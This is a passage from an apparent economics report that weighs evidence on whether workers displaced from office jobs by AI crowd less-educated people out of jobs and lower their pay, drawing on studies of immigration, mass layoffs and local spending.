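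Beaudry and colleagues assume crowding in this model, which limits what the model can add to the evidence. Graduates moved into lower-level jobs while fewer high-school graduates worked, but the data do not show that one caused the other. Over the same years, factories were losing business to Chinese imports, and a housing boom temporarily created many construction jobs. Beaudry and colleagues acknowledge that other models could explain the same patterns, including ones with different causes before and after 2000.

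Their work does show why this kind of harm may not show up in wage data. The less-educated people who lose their jobs tend to be the lowest paid, and when they stop working they drop out of the average. In their simulation, the average wage rises slightly while employment falls. In the American data, average wages held up after 2000 as the share of people in work declined.

### Most underemployed graduates are not baristas

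Only some of the jobs that underemployed graduates take are non-knowledge work. A graduate employed as an executive assistant may count as underemployed although she works at a computer all day. If a laid-off analyst takes a job like this, the analyst may crowd out a clerk, but cooks and drivers face no new competition.

Economists Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz studied the jobs that recent American graduates took after the 2008 recession. Equitable Growth's *Underemployment for recent U.S. college graduates* reports their findings that most underemployed graduates were not in barista-type jobs and that underemployment was mostly temporary. It also notes that temporary underemployment may be on a long upward trend.

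"Mostly temporary" is hard to reconcile with Barnichon and Zylberberg's average of five years. Age probably explains part of the difference. A 23-year-old in her first job has better prospects of moving up than a 45-year-old who has worked in sales for a decade, and their average includes both. The average could also be five years if many people leave within a year or two and others never leave.

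The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, measures underemployment by using a survey of job requirements to decide which occupations need a degree. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The unemployment rate for graduates in this age group was 5.2%, the lowest in more than a year.

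Underemployment rose while unemployment fell, which could mean that graduates were giving up on office jobs and taking other work. Fairlie and Wu's results don't rule this out. But the change is small. The underemployment rate was already 42.5% at the end of 2025, its highest since 2020, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) describes the rise over three years as slight.

If about seven million graduates aged 22 to 27 have jobs, a rise of one percentage point in the share whose jobs don't require a degree adds 70,000 people to those jobs. Even if all of them went into non-knowledge work, they would increase its workforce by only 0.1%. Most of the 42.5% reflects a pattern that existed long before AI could do office work.

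A higher figure, 52%, also circulates widely. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, traces it to a 2024 study by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute, which left out the 38% of graduates who went on to earn a further degree. The study also found that 45% of the graduates it included were still underemployed ten years after leaving university. If nobody with a further degree were underemployed, the ten-year rate for all graduates would be 28%, but some of them surely are, so the true rate is higher.

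The number of graduates in low-wage jobs would be more useful for the crowding question. The New York Fed used to publish separate figures for underemployed graduates in low-wage jobs and in good jobs that don't need a degree, but it stopped updating them in 2023. The headline underemployment rate can't show whether graduates who have failed to get office jobs since then have become sales managers or waiters.

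### Do employers prefer the better-qualified applicant?

The most direct test of ranking is to send employers invented applications that differ in quality. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo did this to study how long-term unemployment affects job prospects. They sent four résumés to each advertised job, two stronger and two weaker. Barnichon and Zylberberg reanalysed the results in their 2014 draft. Employers contacted about 4.4% of applicants, and the stronger résumés had a callback rate about 35% higher than the weaker ones for the same vacancy.

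A 35% advantage is much weaker than the model's rule that the more skilled applicant always wins. If one graduate and one non-graduate compete for a job, and the graduate is 35% more likely to get it, she would get it about 57% of the time. The 35% is also for callbacks, not job offers, and the advantage might grow or shrink at interview. The jobs were in sales, customer service and office support, where a stronger résumé is useful. A restaurant looking for a line cook might care much less about a degree.

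Other evidence for ranking comes from complete lists of applicants. Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015), in *Who Gets Hired?*, model a firm with a limited number of positions, for example one for a programmer and one for a data-entry clerk. If two good programmers apply, the better one gets the programming job and "bumps" the other into data entry. If neither applicant can program, the better one gets the data-entry job and the other stays unemployed. Whether an applicant is hired, and for which job, therefore depends on who else applies.

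Lazear and colleagues tested for bumping on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work now called Upwork. Its records for 2006 to 2010 list every applicant for each job, with their past ratings and the hourly wage they asked for. They conclude that the data support their model. They also cite a study of a job-search website where people first applied for jobs that matched their education, then for jobs at all levels as their search went on.

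Applicants on oDesk name their own price, so a less experienced person can compete by asking for less. A school-leaver applying for a minimum-wage café job can't do that, which probably makes ranking more harmful to him. But many freelance jobs are short, so the client has little reason to worry that a highly qualified worker will soon leave, while a café manager who has to train each new employee has more.

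In experiments reported in *Too Good to Hire?* (Galperin, Hahl and colleagues, 2020), hiring managers were less willing to hire the most capable candidates than those who were merely good enough. They expected the most capable candidates to be less committed, partly because those candidates would have better offers elsewhere. This kind of reluctance protects less-educated applicants from competition, and the ranking model leaves it out.

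AI could weaken that protection. Managers reject an overqualified analyst because they think she will return to office work. If they come to believe she has no office work to return to, she becomes a safer hire. Managers' reluctance to hire overqualified applicants would protect school-leavers fairly well if AI displaces a few analysts, but poorly if it displaces most of them.

Graduates have their own reasons to avoid jobs below their level. In *Unemployment, Underemployment, and Employment Opportunities*, Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2015) sent employers invented résumés from recent graduates with different work histories. Applicants who had taken jobs below their level received fewer interview requests than those with matching jobs, while spells of unemployment made no clear difference. A graduate who hopes for an office job may therefore do better to wait for one than to work in a café,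 but this reason to wait disappears if she no longer expects an office to hire her.

Employers can also screen out non-graduates before anyone applies, by asking for a degree in the advertisement. Lazear and colleagues note that Modestino, Shoag and Ballance found American employers raised their requirements when job seekers became more plentiful in the recession after 2008. A non-graduate who would once have lost to a graduate at interview now cannot apply. Higher requirements also make the underemployment figures harder to interpret. Some employers may ask for a degree simply because they can get graduates, while others may have made the job harder, in which case a graduate who takes it isn't really overqualified.

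All of this concerns jobs where a manager chooses between applicants for a limited number of places. Uber accepts anyone who meets its requirements, so a former product manager who starts driving can cause wage crowding but not job crowding. Where managers do rank applicants, she has an advantage only if they think she would do the job better. A builder who needs a bricklayer, for example, will probably choose an applicant with bricklaying experience over her.

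### Job seekers who compete in the same town

Résumé experiments show which applicants employers prefer, but not whether other people end up without work. To find that out, researchers need to change the number or competitiveness of some job seekers in certain places, then compare the other job seekers there with similar people elsewhere.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a French programme that gave intensive job-search help to young people who had some higher education and had been unemployed for at least six months. The researchers randomly varied the share of eligible people offered help across 235 areas, from none to all. This let them compare people who received no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

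Eight months later, the people offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but this gain did not last. Part of it came at the expense of eligible job seekers in the same areas who were not offered help. Those job seekers lost the most in weak labour markets, as the ranking model predicts, because fewer vacancies there would otherwise have stayed empty.

The losses were also larger where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated people. This gives less support to the idea that unemployment passes downward, because it suggests that educated job seekers mostly displace one another. But the programme helped them find jobs when employers still wanted educated workers and the jobs they had trained for were still open.

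Austria provides the opposite case, in which competition for jobs fell. From 1988 to 1993, the government let unemployed people aged 50 and over in certain regions claim benefits for up to four years, and many of them searched less. Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller (2015), in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs*, found that job seekers in those regions who did not qualify for the longer benefits got work faster than similar people elsewhere and were less likely to become long-term unemployed. The effect was largest at the programme's peak and disappeared as the government wound it down.

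The Austrian result suggests that employers do not quickly adjust the number of vacancies to match the number of job seekers. If they did, the withdrawal of older job seekers would not have affected the others. It is therefore reasonable to expect that additional job seekers would make it harder for others to find work, at least for a few years. However, the older workers had often done the same kinds of jobs as the people who benefited from their absence, whereas a former analyst applying to a care home has not done the same kind of work as the other applicants.

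Neither experiment compares graduates with non-graduates competing for the same lower-level job. Dutch research by Gautier and colleagues comes closer by using worker turnover within firms to test whether better-educated people crowd out less-educated ones. Barnichon and Zylberberg cite it as "some empirical support" for crowding out. The evidence that job seekers displace others like themselves is much stronger than the evidence that graduates displace non-graduates. One experienced waiter applying to the café probably reduces a school-leaver's chances of getting the job more than one former analyst does, unless analysts start applying in much larger numbers.

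## Whether new entrants lower wages in the occupations they join

Where employers have room to cut pay, or customers pay workers directly, newcomers can lower earnings as well as take jobs. To measure the effect on earnings, economists have to estimate what wages in the occupation would have been without the newcomers.

Comparing pay in occupations that gained many newcomers with pay in those that gained few can misstate how newcomers affect pay, because people choose which occupation to join. Suppose care homes are short of staff, which alone would raise carers' pay by 5%. The higher pay attracts former office workers, who add 10% to the number of carers and lower pay by 3%, so carers' pay rises by 2%. A comparison with cooks, whose pay and number stayed the same, would suggest that newcomers raised carers' pay by 2%, when they lowered it by 3%.

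The error can also go the other way. People with few options may enter occupations where pay was already falling, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute the fall to their arrival. Researchers therefore look for arrivals caused by something unrelated to pay in the receiving occupation, such as a change in border law. Most of the events they have found involve immigrants.

### Soviet professionals in Israel

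The closest parallel to displaced knowledge workers is probably the migration to Israel after the Soviet Union lifted its limits on emigration. *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (Friedberg, 1997) reports that it increased Israel's population by 12% in the first half of the 1990s. The immigrants had slightly more schooling than Israelis. Many had been engineers, managers, physicians and teachers, but in Israel their most common jobs were service worker, welder and housemaid. In 1994 they earned about 45% less per hour than Israelis.

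Friedberg compared the pay of Israelis in different occupations between 1989 and 1994. Where immigrants added 10% to an occupation's workforce, Israelis' pay ended up roughly 3% to 6% lower than in occupations without immigrants. But immigrants who spoke little Hebrew may have gone into occupations where pay was doing badly anyway.

To deal with this, Friedberg used the jobs immigrants had held in the Soviet Union to predict how many would enter each occupation in Israel. They had chosen those jobs without knowing how Israeli pay would change in the 1990s. Using only this predicted part of the inflow, she estimated that a 10% inflow raised pay by 7% rather than lowering it. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it makes a fall of much more than 1% unlikely. The published version, *The Impact Of Mass Migration On The Israeli Labor Market* (2001), reaches the same conclusion.

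This is weaker evidence against crowding than it looks. The method relies on immigrants who found work in or near their old occupations, and many did not. The correlation between the number of immigrants who had worked in an occupation before emigrating and the number who worked in it in Israel was only 0.37. An engineer who became a cleaner added to the actual number of cleaners but not to the predicted number. If immigrants lowered cleaners' pay but not engineers' pay, Friedberg's method could miss the harm to non-knowledge workers, which is the harm at issue here.

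Friedberg also mentions anecdotal evidence that immigrants in medicine and high-tech firms took entry-level jobs and pushed Israelis up into supervisory ones. Newcomers could help incumbents similarly in a care home that needs more team leaders, but drivers have few supervisory jobs to move into.

### How long the effect lasted

Cohen-Goldner and Paserman (2004), in *The Dynamic Impact of Immigration on Natives' Labor Market Outcomes*, followed Israeli wages until 1999 and separated immigrants by how long they had been in the country. When new arrivals added 10% to an occupation, Israeli men's wages there fell by about 2% and women's by 2.8%. The effect disappeared after five to seven years. When the researchers assumed that immigrants had the same effect however long ago they had arrived, they found no effect on men's wages and a fall of only 1.1% for women. An average over a decade can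 therefore understate a temporary fall in wages.

Investment is a more likely reason the effect faded than immigrants leaving for better jobs. Those departures can't fully explain it, since the estimates count immigrants who were still in the occupation. *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) found that capital per worker in Israel stayed almost constant, after adjusting for immigrants' productivity. If employers buy more equipment and open more workplaces as the workforce grows, output per worker need not fall for long.

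Differences in wage growth between occupations could also explain this pattern. If immigrants started in occupations with slow wage growth and later moved to ones with fast wage growth, new arrivals would appear to lower wages and long-established immigrants would not, even if neither had any effect. Cohen-Goldner and Paserman tested this by allowing each occupation its own wage trend. The estimated short-run effect on men's wages halved, and the estimates for both sexes remained negative but were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A temporary wage fall of 2% to 3% for a 10% inflow is plausible but not firmly established.

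They found no clear effect on whether Israelis had jobs. However, their sample excluded people who had been unemployed for more than a year, who would be among those hurt most by crowding out. A separate study, Goldner and Paserman's *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, found that Israelis were generally more likely to stop working where there were more immigrants. For men, this link became much weaker once the researchers accounted for immigrants' choices of where to work.

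### Educated immigrants in low-paid British jobs

Economists call it "downgrading" when immigrants earn less, or work in lower occupations, than natives with the same education and experience. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2016), in *The Impact of Immigration*, give the example of a Polish surgeon who works as a nurse in Britain, at least at first. They find that recent immigrants earned about 13% less than comparable natives in Britain, 16% less in the United States and 18% less in Germany.

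Downgrading makes it hard to tell which workers compete with each other. Many studies assume that immigrants compete with natives who have the same education and experience. When Cohen-Goldner and Paserman grouped workers this way, immigration seemed to raise Israelis' wages, probably because the immigrant engineers grouped with Israeli graduates were working in factories or cleaning houses. A study of displaced professionals would make the same mistake if it measured their effect on other graduates' pay after those professionals had become carers.

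Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Immigration along the Distribution of Wages* by estimating how immigration into British regions affected low, middle and high wages among natives, without sorting immigrants into groups. Immigration reduced wages in the lowest-paid fifth of the distribution and slightly raised them further up. This pattern matches the jobs immigrants held, which were mostly low-paid despite their education.

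An inflow of immigrants equal to 1% of the native population lowered the wage at the 10th percentile (a tenth of natives earn less than this) by about 0.5% and raised the wage at the 90th by 0.4%. CReAM, the migration research centre at University College London that publicised the study, put the loss at only 0.7 pence an hour at the 10th percentile and the gain at about 1.5 pence at the median. *Inequality and Immigration* (Dustmann, Kastis and Preston, 2023) extended the work to later years, when immigration was higher, and still found only a small effect.

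The British results show that an inflow of well-educated people can lower pay at the bottom while raising the average. They also show that the effect need not be large when the inflow is gradual and the economy is growing, as Britain's was for most of this period.

### Czech commuters in German border towns

The cleanest test comes from Bavaria. Fourteen months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, Germany began letting Czechs work, but not live, in towns near the border. Within two years, Czech commuters made up almost 10% of employment in the towns closest to the border, while towns more than 50 kilometres away received hardly any. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2017), in *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment*, used distance from the border to predict how many commuters each town would receive. They compared 291 border municipalities with each other and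 with 1,259 similar ones further inland.

The table shows how German workers' wages and local employment had changed after three years for every 1% that commuters added to a town's employment.

| German workers | Wages | Number employed in the town |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.13% | −0.93% |
| Unskilled | −0.20% | −1.37% |
| Skilled | −0.11% | −0.50% |
| All, without using distance to predict the inflow | −0.06% | −0.26% |

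For every 100 Czechs who started work, about 93 fewer Germans had jobs in the town, so total employment barely grew. Wages fell so little by comparison that a study of wages alone would have missed most of the harm. This fall was relative to wages in other towns, as German workers' real wages were growing by about 3% a year at the time.

The last row gives estimates from a simple comparison that ignores why people went where they did. Czechs tended to take jobs in towns that were already doing well, so this comparison shows less than half the fall in wages and less than a third of the fall in employment.

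Average wages can also hide the effect, as in Beaudry and colleagues' simulation, because the lowest-paid people drop out of the average. Dustmann and colleagues found a fall in wages when they followed the same people from one year to the next, but not when they compared the average wage of everyone employed in 1990 with that of everyone employed in 1993.

Most Germans who already had jobs kept them. Employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer Germans from outside the town's workforce, including unemployed people. About a third of the fall came from people moving to jobs elsewhere or not moving in, so the number of Germans without any job rose by less than 93 for every 100 commuters. Among skilled workers, pay fell most for people under 30 and employment fell most for people over 50. Employers may have found it harder to cut older workers' pay, and older workers could claim more generous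 unemployment and pension benefits.

Dustmann and colleagues give several reasons why this inflow may have been unusually harmful. The commuters went home each evening and spent little of their pay in German shops. They arrived suddenly, in an area with little experience of immigration. Firms may also have expected the policy to be temporary and so seen little reason to build premises for a larger workforce. The first two conditions could easily apply to a sudden wave of displaced office workers.

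### The dispute over Miami

In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States. Many settled in Miami, increasing the city's labour force by 7% or 8% within months. Economists have disagreed about the effect on wages ever since. The figures below come from a comparison of studies in Dustmann and colleagues' 2016 article.

David Card's 1990 study implies that white workers' wages were about 1% lower two years later, compared with wages in similar cities. George Borjas's 2015 estimate, which covers only workers who had not finished high school, implies that their wages fell by about 21%. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov looked at high-school dropouts a year later and found that their wages rose by about 4%.

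Both later studies used the same government surveys but differed on which years and cities to compare and, above all, on whose wages to count. Borjas studied non-Hispanic men of prime working age, but the surveys included very few of them in Miami. Peri and Yasenov also included women and non-Cuban Hispanic workers. This made their sample larger, but it might include workers whose wages the Cubans affected less.

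The results are less contradictory than they appear, because both are imprecise. For each 1% added to the labour force, Borjas's 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.5% fall in wages to a 4.7% fall. Peri and Yasenov's runs from a 0.9% fall to a 2% rise. A fall of between 0.5% and 0.9% would be consistent with both.

Card suggested that Miami was unusually well prepared for the Cubans. More than a third of its population was already foreign-born, and it had clothing and textile firms that employed many unskilled workers. The Miami evidence comes from only one city and a few dozen relevant workers in each survey, so it deserves much less weight than the evidence from the German border towns.

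### Incumbents who change tasks

People already in an occupation can avoid some of the competition by doing different work. *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages* (Peri and Sparber, 2009) found that when less-educated immigrants arrived in American states, less-educated natives moved from manual tasks to ones that involved more communication. A native farm labourer, for example, might become a supervisor. Because communication jobs tended to pay better, this limited the damage to natives' wages.

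Whether incumbents can escape this way depends on what the newcomers are bad at. Recent immigrants often speak the local language less well than natives, so natives have an advantage in jobs that involve talking to customers or coordinating staff. A former product manager would probably compete hardest for those jobs. If she joined a restaurant, she might be slower than the experienced waiters at carrying plates but better placed to become the manager. Incumbents would then have to specialise in physical work, which may offer fewer ways to earn more.

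### What happens after mass layoffs

When a large local employer lays off many people, they compete with other residents for jobs. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) studies German districts where a large plant in a trading industry, such as manufacturing, cut at least 500 jobs. The layoffs removed 1.9% of a district's jobs on average.

Four years later, other firms in these districts had 1.4% fewer employees than similar firms elsewhere. The local unemployment rate was about half a percentage point higher, but wages had not fallen persistently. As in the border towns, employment adjusted more than wages.

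These results cannot show how much harm the laid-off workers did by competing for jobs, because the layoffs also reduced other firms' need for staff. Firms in the same broad industry as the plant lost the most employment, and an influx of job seekers is unlikely to have reduced their demand for workers. Gathmann and colleagues think firms become less productive when a large neighbour shrinks, for example because they learn less from one another. Lower local spending also explains part of the loss.

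Smaller layoffs may do less damage. In *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, vom Berge and Schmillen (2023) also studied Germany and found that spillovers to other local employers softened the loss of jobs. Firms short of staff may welcome workers from a closed plant, but they may be unable to absorb thousands at once or lose business themselves.

In Gathmann and colleagues' study, workers under 50 who had jobs in the district before the layoff were no less likely to be employed four years later, because many found work outside it. Those over 50 rarely moved, and their chance of being employed fell by 3.4 percentage points. If AI reduced demand for office work in every city at once, moving would help much less.

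### Routine workers who moved into services

In the United States, many people have already moved from office and factory jobs into hands-on service work. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, studied the decades after 1980, when computers were taking over routine tasks. They found that service jobs such as caring, cleaning and serving food grew more in areas with more routine work. Yet pay in these jobs rose along with employment.

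The rise in both pay and employment is a good reason to doubt that a large inflow must lower pay. Demand for the services must have grown faster than the number of people willing to provide them at the old wage. But pay might have risen more without the newcomers. If demand alone would have raised pay by 15% and newcomers lowered it by 5%, pay would still have risen by about 10%.

In Autor and Thompson's study, by contrast, inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers grew. The two cases differed because of how much demand grew, and demand for care or cooking may not grow as quickly as office workers lose their jobs.

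No study, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have directly estimated how much displaced office workers lower the pay of people in the occupations they enter. Researchers could do so by adapting Friedberg's method. Records of past job changes show which occupations people usually enter after leaving accounting, marketing or programming. Researchers could combine these records with AI-related job losses in each city to predict how many newcomers each local occupation would receive, then compare the pay of workers already in that occupation with pay in the same occupation elsewhere. They would also have to separate the effect of the newcomers from the effect of lower spending by people who had lost office jobs, perhaps by looking at work whose customers live in other cities.

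### The estimates on one scale

The most useful measure of crowding is the percentage change in incumbents' wages when an occupation's workforce grows by 1%. Only some studies measure this. Others measure the effect of a 1% rise in the workforce of a whole town or region, so the table shows which group grew in each study. It also includes Card's 2001 study of occupations across American cities, which is listed in Dustmann and colleagues' 2016 comparison.

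| Study | Group that grew by 1% | Change in incumbents' wages |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Goldner and Paserman, new arrivals | An occupation in Israel | −0.20% (men), −0.28% (women) |
| Cohen-Goldner and Paserman, after five to seven years | An occupation in Israel | About zero |
| Friedberg, inflow predicted from former jobs | An occupation in Israel | +0.72% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Card (2001) | An occupation in an American city | −0.10% |
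| Dustmann and colleagues (2017) | A German border town | −0.13% (all), −0.20% (unskilled) |
| Dustmann and colleagues (2013) | A British region | −0.52% (10th percentile) |
| Borjas | Miami | −2.63% (high-school dropouts) |
| Peri and Yasenov | Miami | +0.56% (high-school dropouts) |

The British and Miami figures would be closer to the others if they were calculated relative to growth in the low-paid workforce alone. For instance, if immigrants were twice as likely as natives to hold low-paid jobs, a 1% inflow into a British region would add 2% to its low-paid workforce. Wages at the 10th percentile would then fall by about 0.26% for each 1% growth in that workforce.

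A reasonable estimate is therefore that, in the first few years, pay in an occupation falls by 0.1% to 0.3% for each 1% increase in its workforce. AI may have redirected 600,000 young people from office work, though that figure is generous. If all of them went into easily entered occupations, they would increase the workforce there by almost 4% and lower pay by about 0.4% to 1.1%. If a tenth of all knowledge workers entered the same occupations, the workforce would grow by 56%, and the same range would imply a fall in pay of roughly 4% to 12%. This second calculation is much less reliable, because no study in the table observed an inflow that large across a whole low-paid sector.

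Estimates from single towns could understate how much a national shock would lower wages. The border-town results fit the textbook approximation from the start of this report, in which the wage falls by the growth in supply divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities. Dustmann and colleagues' figures imply a demand elasticity of 0.54. German employment fell about seven times as much as wages, which gives a supply elasticity of about 6.9. Dividing a 1% inflow by the sum, 7.4, gives the observed wage fall of 0.13%. Wages fell so little because so many Germans stopped working in the town or never started, although the numbers would be the same if employers could not cut wages.

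People can leave a town much more easily than a country's labour market. Dustmann and colleagues' 2016 article cites estimates of the elasticity of labour supply, or how strongly the number of people working responds to wages, of 1.5 to 5 for American metropolitan areas but only about 0.25 nationally. With a supply elasticity of 0.25 and a demand elasticity of 0.54, newcomers equal to 1% of the workforce would lower pay by about 1.3%, several times more than in most of the studies.

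That figure is probably too high for a single occupation. Drivers who cannot move to another city can still become warehouse workers, and employers can expand over time. Israel is small enough for Friedberg to treat as a single labour market, so people could not avoid the immigrants by moving to another city. Even so, pay fell by 0.2% to 0.3% in the short run. But comparisons between occupations miss any fall in pay common to all of them, which would matter if displaced workers spread across most low-paid work.

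### How displaced professionals differ from immigrants

A laid-off American accountant already speaks the language, knows how to apply for jobs and may have a driving licence and a car. She could therefore compete with incumbents sooner than a newly arrived immigrant. Cohen-Goldner and Paserman point out that immigrants who are at first poor substitutes for local workers may have little effect on wages when they arrive and more as they learn. Displaced professionals would probably have most of their effect early, at least in jobs that need little training.

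Immigrants who take jobs below their qualifications can often return to their old occupations later. A Soviet physician who cleaned houses in Tel Aviv could learn Hebrew, obtain an Israeli licence and return to medicine, leaving fewer people competing for cleaning work. An accountant displaced by AI already has the licence and the language, but she has much less chance of going back if there is little accounting left for people to do. Wages in Israel recovered within several years, but they might take longer to recover from an inflow of people who have no better job to return to.

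Their expectations could have the opposite effect. Soviet immigrants accepted hourly pay far below what Israelis earned, and many had no savings. If many displaced professionals can afford to hold out for office work, the inflow will be smaller and more gradual, which gives employers time to expand. Those who run out of money may then accept almost any wage.

Immigrants also add to the population, so they create work as well as compete for it. Israel's newcomers, for example, needed food, housing and haircuts. The Czech commuters added workers but few customers. Displaced professionals would add workers but no new customers, since they already used the local restaurants and hairdressers, and many would now have less to spend.

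## How spending and investment change the demand for non-knowledge work

Former office workers who take up driving or cooking lower pay only if demand for that work grows more slowly than the number of people doing it. AI may raise demand for some of this work by making other things cheaper, which leaves people with more to spend on meals and home repairs. Companies building data centres also need electricians. But office workers who lose their salaries have less to spend on restaurants and builders, which lowers demand.

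### More money for meals and haircuts

AI can lower the price of services such as tax advice, insurance and software. Suppose a household spends a tenth of its budget on these and their prices fall by 30%. It can buy everything it did before and have 3% of its budget left. If it spends 1.2% more on restaurants for every 1% rise in its real income, its restaurant spending grows by 3.6%. If all households did the same, restaurants could hire about 3.6% more cooks without cutting pay.

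Customers gain less if firms keep the savings as profit. Some of their gain may also come at other people's expense. For example, tax advice might get cheaper partly because accountants earn less. The wage models in the next section include the part of the gain that comes from higher output, as a scale effect.

Highly paid Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on services that replace housework, such as cleaning, gardening and eating out, because their time is worth more. In *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (2013), Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa estimate that this spending may explain about a third of the 1990s growth in low-skill service employment among people without a degree.

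The same link would reduce demand for non-knowledge work if AI displaced those customers. A laid-off manager has less money and more time, so she has more reason to clean her own house instead of hiring a cleaner.

### Data centres and the trades

Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, expect it to keep rising as developers build the many centres they have announced. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2% of US output, with some 2,800 data centres planned. It also found that building data centres seemed to be increasing hiring in construction.

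This helps electricians much more than it helps drivers. The new demand is mostly in trades that displaced workers can't enter quickly. Drivers benefit indirectly, when electricians spend their higher pay or when people who would have become drivers train as electricians instead.

The demand may also be temporary, because building up a large stock of data centres takes more people than maintaining it, as in Beaudry and colleagues' example of software systems. Apprentices who start training in 2026 could qualify just as construction slows.

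### What one lost professional job does to a town

Suppose a manager earns $150,000 and spends $20,000 a year on local in-person services, including restaurants, childcare and cleaning. AI replaces her, and she becomes a driver earning $45,000, of which she spends $4,000 on these services. Local businesses lose $16,000 a year in sales. If half of that would have gone to wages, and a full-time service worker costs $40,000 a year, the lost sales would have paid for a fifth of a full-time service job.

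For every five managers who become drivers, the town therefore has five more non-knowledge workers and one fewer non-knowledge job. The lost spending adds about a fifth to the pressure from the managers' arrival. It would hurt cooks and cleaners even if the managers never looked for other work, so a fall in cooks' pay after office layoffs isn't necessarily caused by crowding.

Studies of local job multipliers suggest a larger loss. A multiplier is the number of local jobs that follow when a city gains one job in an industry that sells outside the city. In *Local Multipliers* (2010), Enrico Moretti used American census data from 1980 to 2000 and predicted each city's growth from how its industries were doing nationally. One extra manufacturing job led to about 1.6 jobs in local goods and services, and one extra skilled job led to about 2.5.

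Later estimates are lower than Moretti's 1.6 additional local jobs for each new one. Jasper van Dijk redid Moretti's analysis with a revised method and found about one. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland's 2019 estimates imply roughly 0.3 to 0.7 additional jobs of all kinds. In the German layoffs that Gathmann and colleagues studied, other firms lost roughly 0.7 jobs for each one the plants cut, which matches the upper end of that range, although lower local spending explains only part of the loss.

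These multipliers all exceed the fifth of a job in the example, partly because they include more than one person's spending. A new employer buys from local caterers and lawyers, and it attracts new residents who need homes and schools. A manager who becomes a driver in the same town still needs a home, and her old employer may still be operating. The multipliers are therefore probably too high for AI layoffs at firms that keep operating, and more accurate where the firms close.

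They also leave out what happens to the manager's old salary. If her employer pays $10,000 a year for the AI that replaces her, it has $140,000 left for lower prices, dividends, taxes or investment. The people who receive this money would need to spend about 11% of it on in-person services to replace the $16,000 she no longer spends. They may live in another city, so her town could lose restaurant jobs even if the country did not.

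### CitriniResearch and Citadel Securities

CitriniResearch's scenario assumes that very little of that money comes back. Companies lay off staff and spend some of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and also cut staff to protect their profits. CitriniResearch says this spiral has "no natural brake" because the AI improves with each round.

In the scenario, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, which is spending on things people can put off or do without. When white-collar employment falls by 2%, discretionary spending falls by 3% to 4%.

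If 2% of white-collar workers, all average spenders, stopped their discretionary spending, total discretionary spending would fall by only 1.5%. For it to fall by 3% or 4%, the people laid off must have spent much more than their colleagues, or people who still had jobs must have cut back out of fear. CitriniResearch describes both, so much of the damage in its scenario could depend on how frightened people are, which is hard to forecast.

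*2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), Frank Flight's reply for the trading firm Citadel Securities, appeared two days after the memo. It argues that technology which makes production cheaper normally raises real incomes, and that output can't surge while total demand collapses. In the national accounts, everything a country produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but they still spend or invest some of it.

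The accounting is correct, but it weakens CitriniResearch's scenario less than it seems to. In that scenario, output has fallen for two quarters in a row by mid-2027, and output and spending can fall together. Before that, spending on AI equipment could keep total output growing while restaurants lost customers and needed fewer cooks.

Flight's other main argument is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. CitriniResearch instead assumes that an AI agent does a $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month.

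Carollo and colleagues find that data-centre demand has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, but they also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the cost of a given task would fall unless the price of computing power at least tripled every year. The cost of computing therefore seems unlikely to protect most office jobs for long, though it could slow their loss.

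Citadel Securities also expects democracies to respond with regulation and public spending if many people lose their incomes, whereas in CitriniResearch's scenario politicians are still arguing in mid-2028. Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and no limit on computing power.

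That list seems right for a slump across the whole economy, but crowding can happen under much weaker conditions. Drivers' pay could fall in a growing economy if enough office workers took up driving and the people who gained from AI spent their money on other things.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, attributes a middle position to the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, based on the "Engels' pause". During this period, in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named the pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another since the early 1970s. Such a pause would be consistent with the accounting that Flight relies on, but service workers' customers would still have little more to spend.

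Workers' share of output in the American non-farm business sector fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 that summarises a report by the broadcaster CNBC. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June. But the share has been falling for decades, and pay growth is also settling down after the unusual labour shortages of the pandemic.

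### The job market for people without degrees

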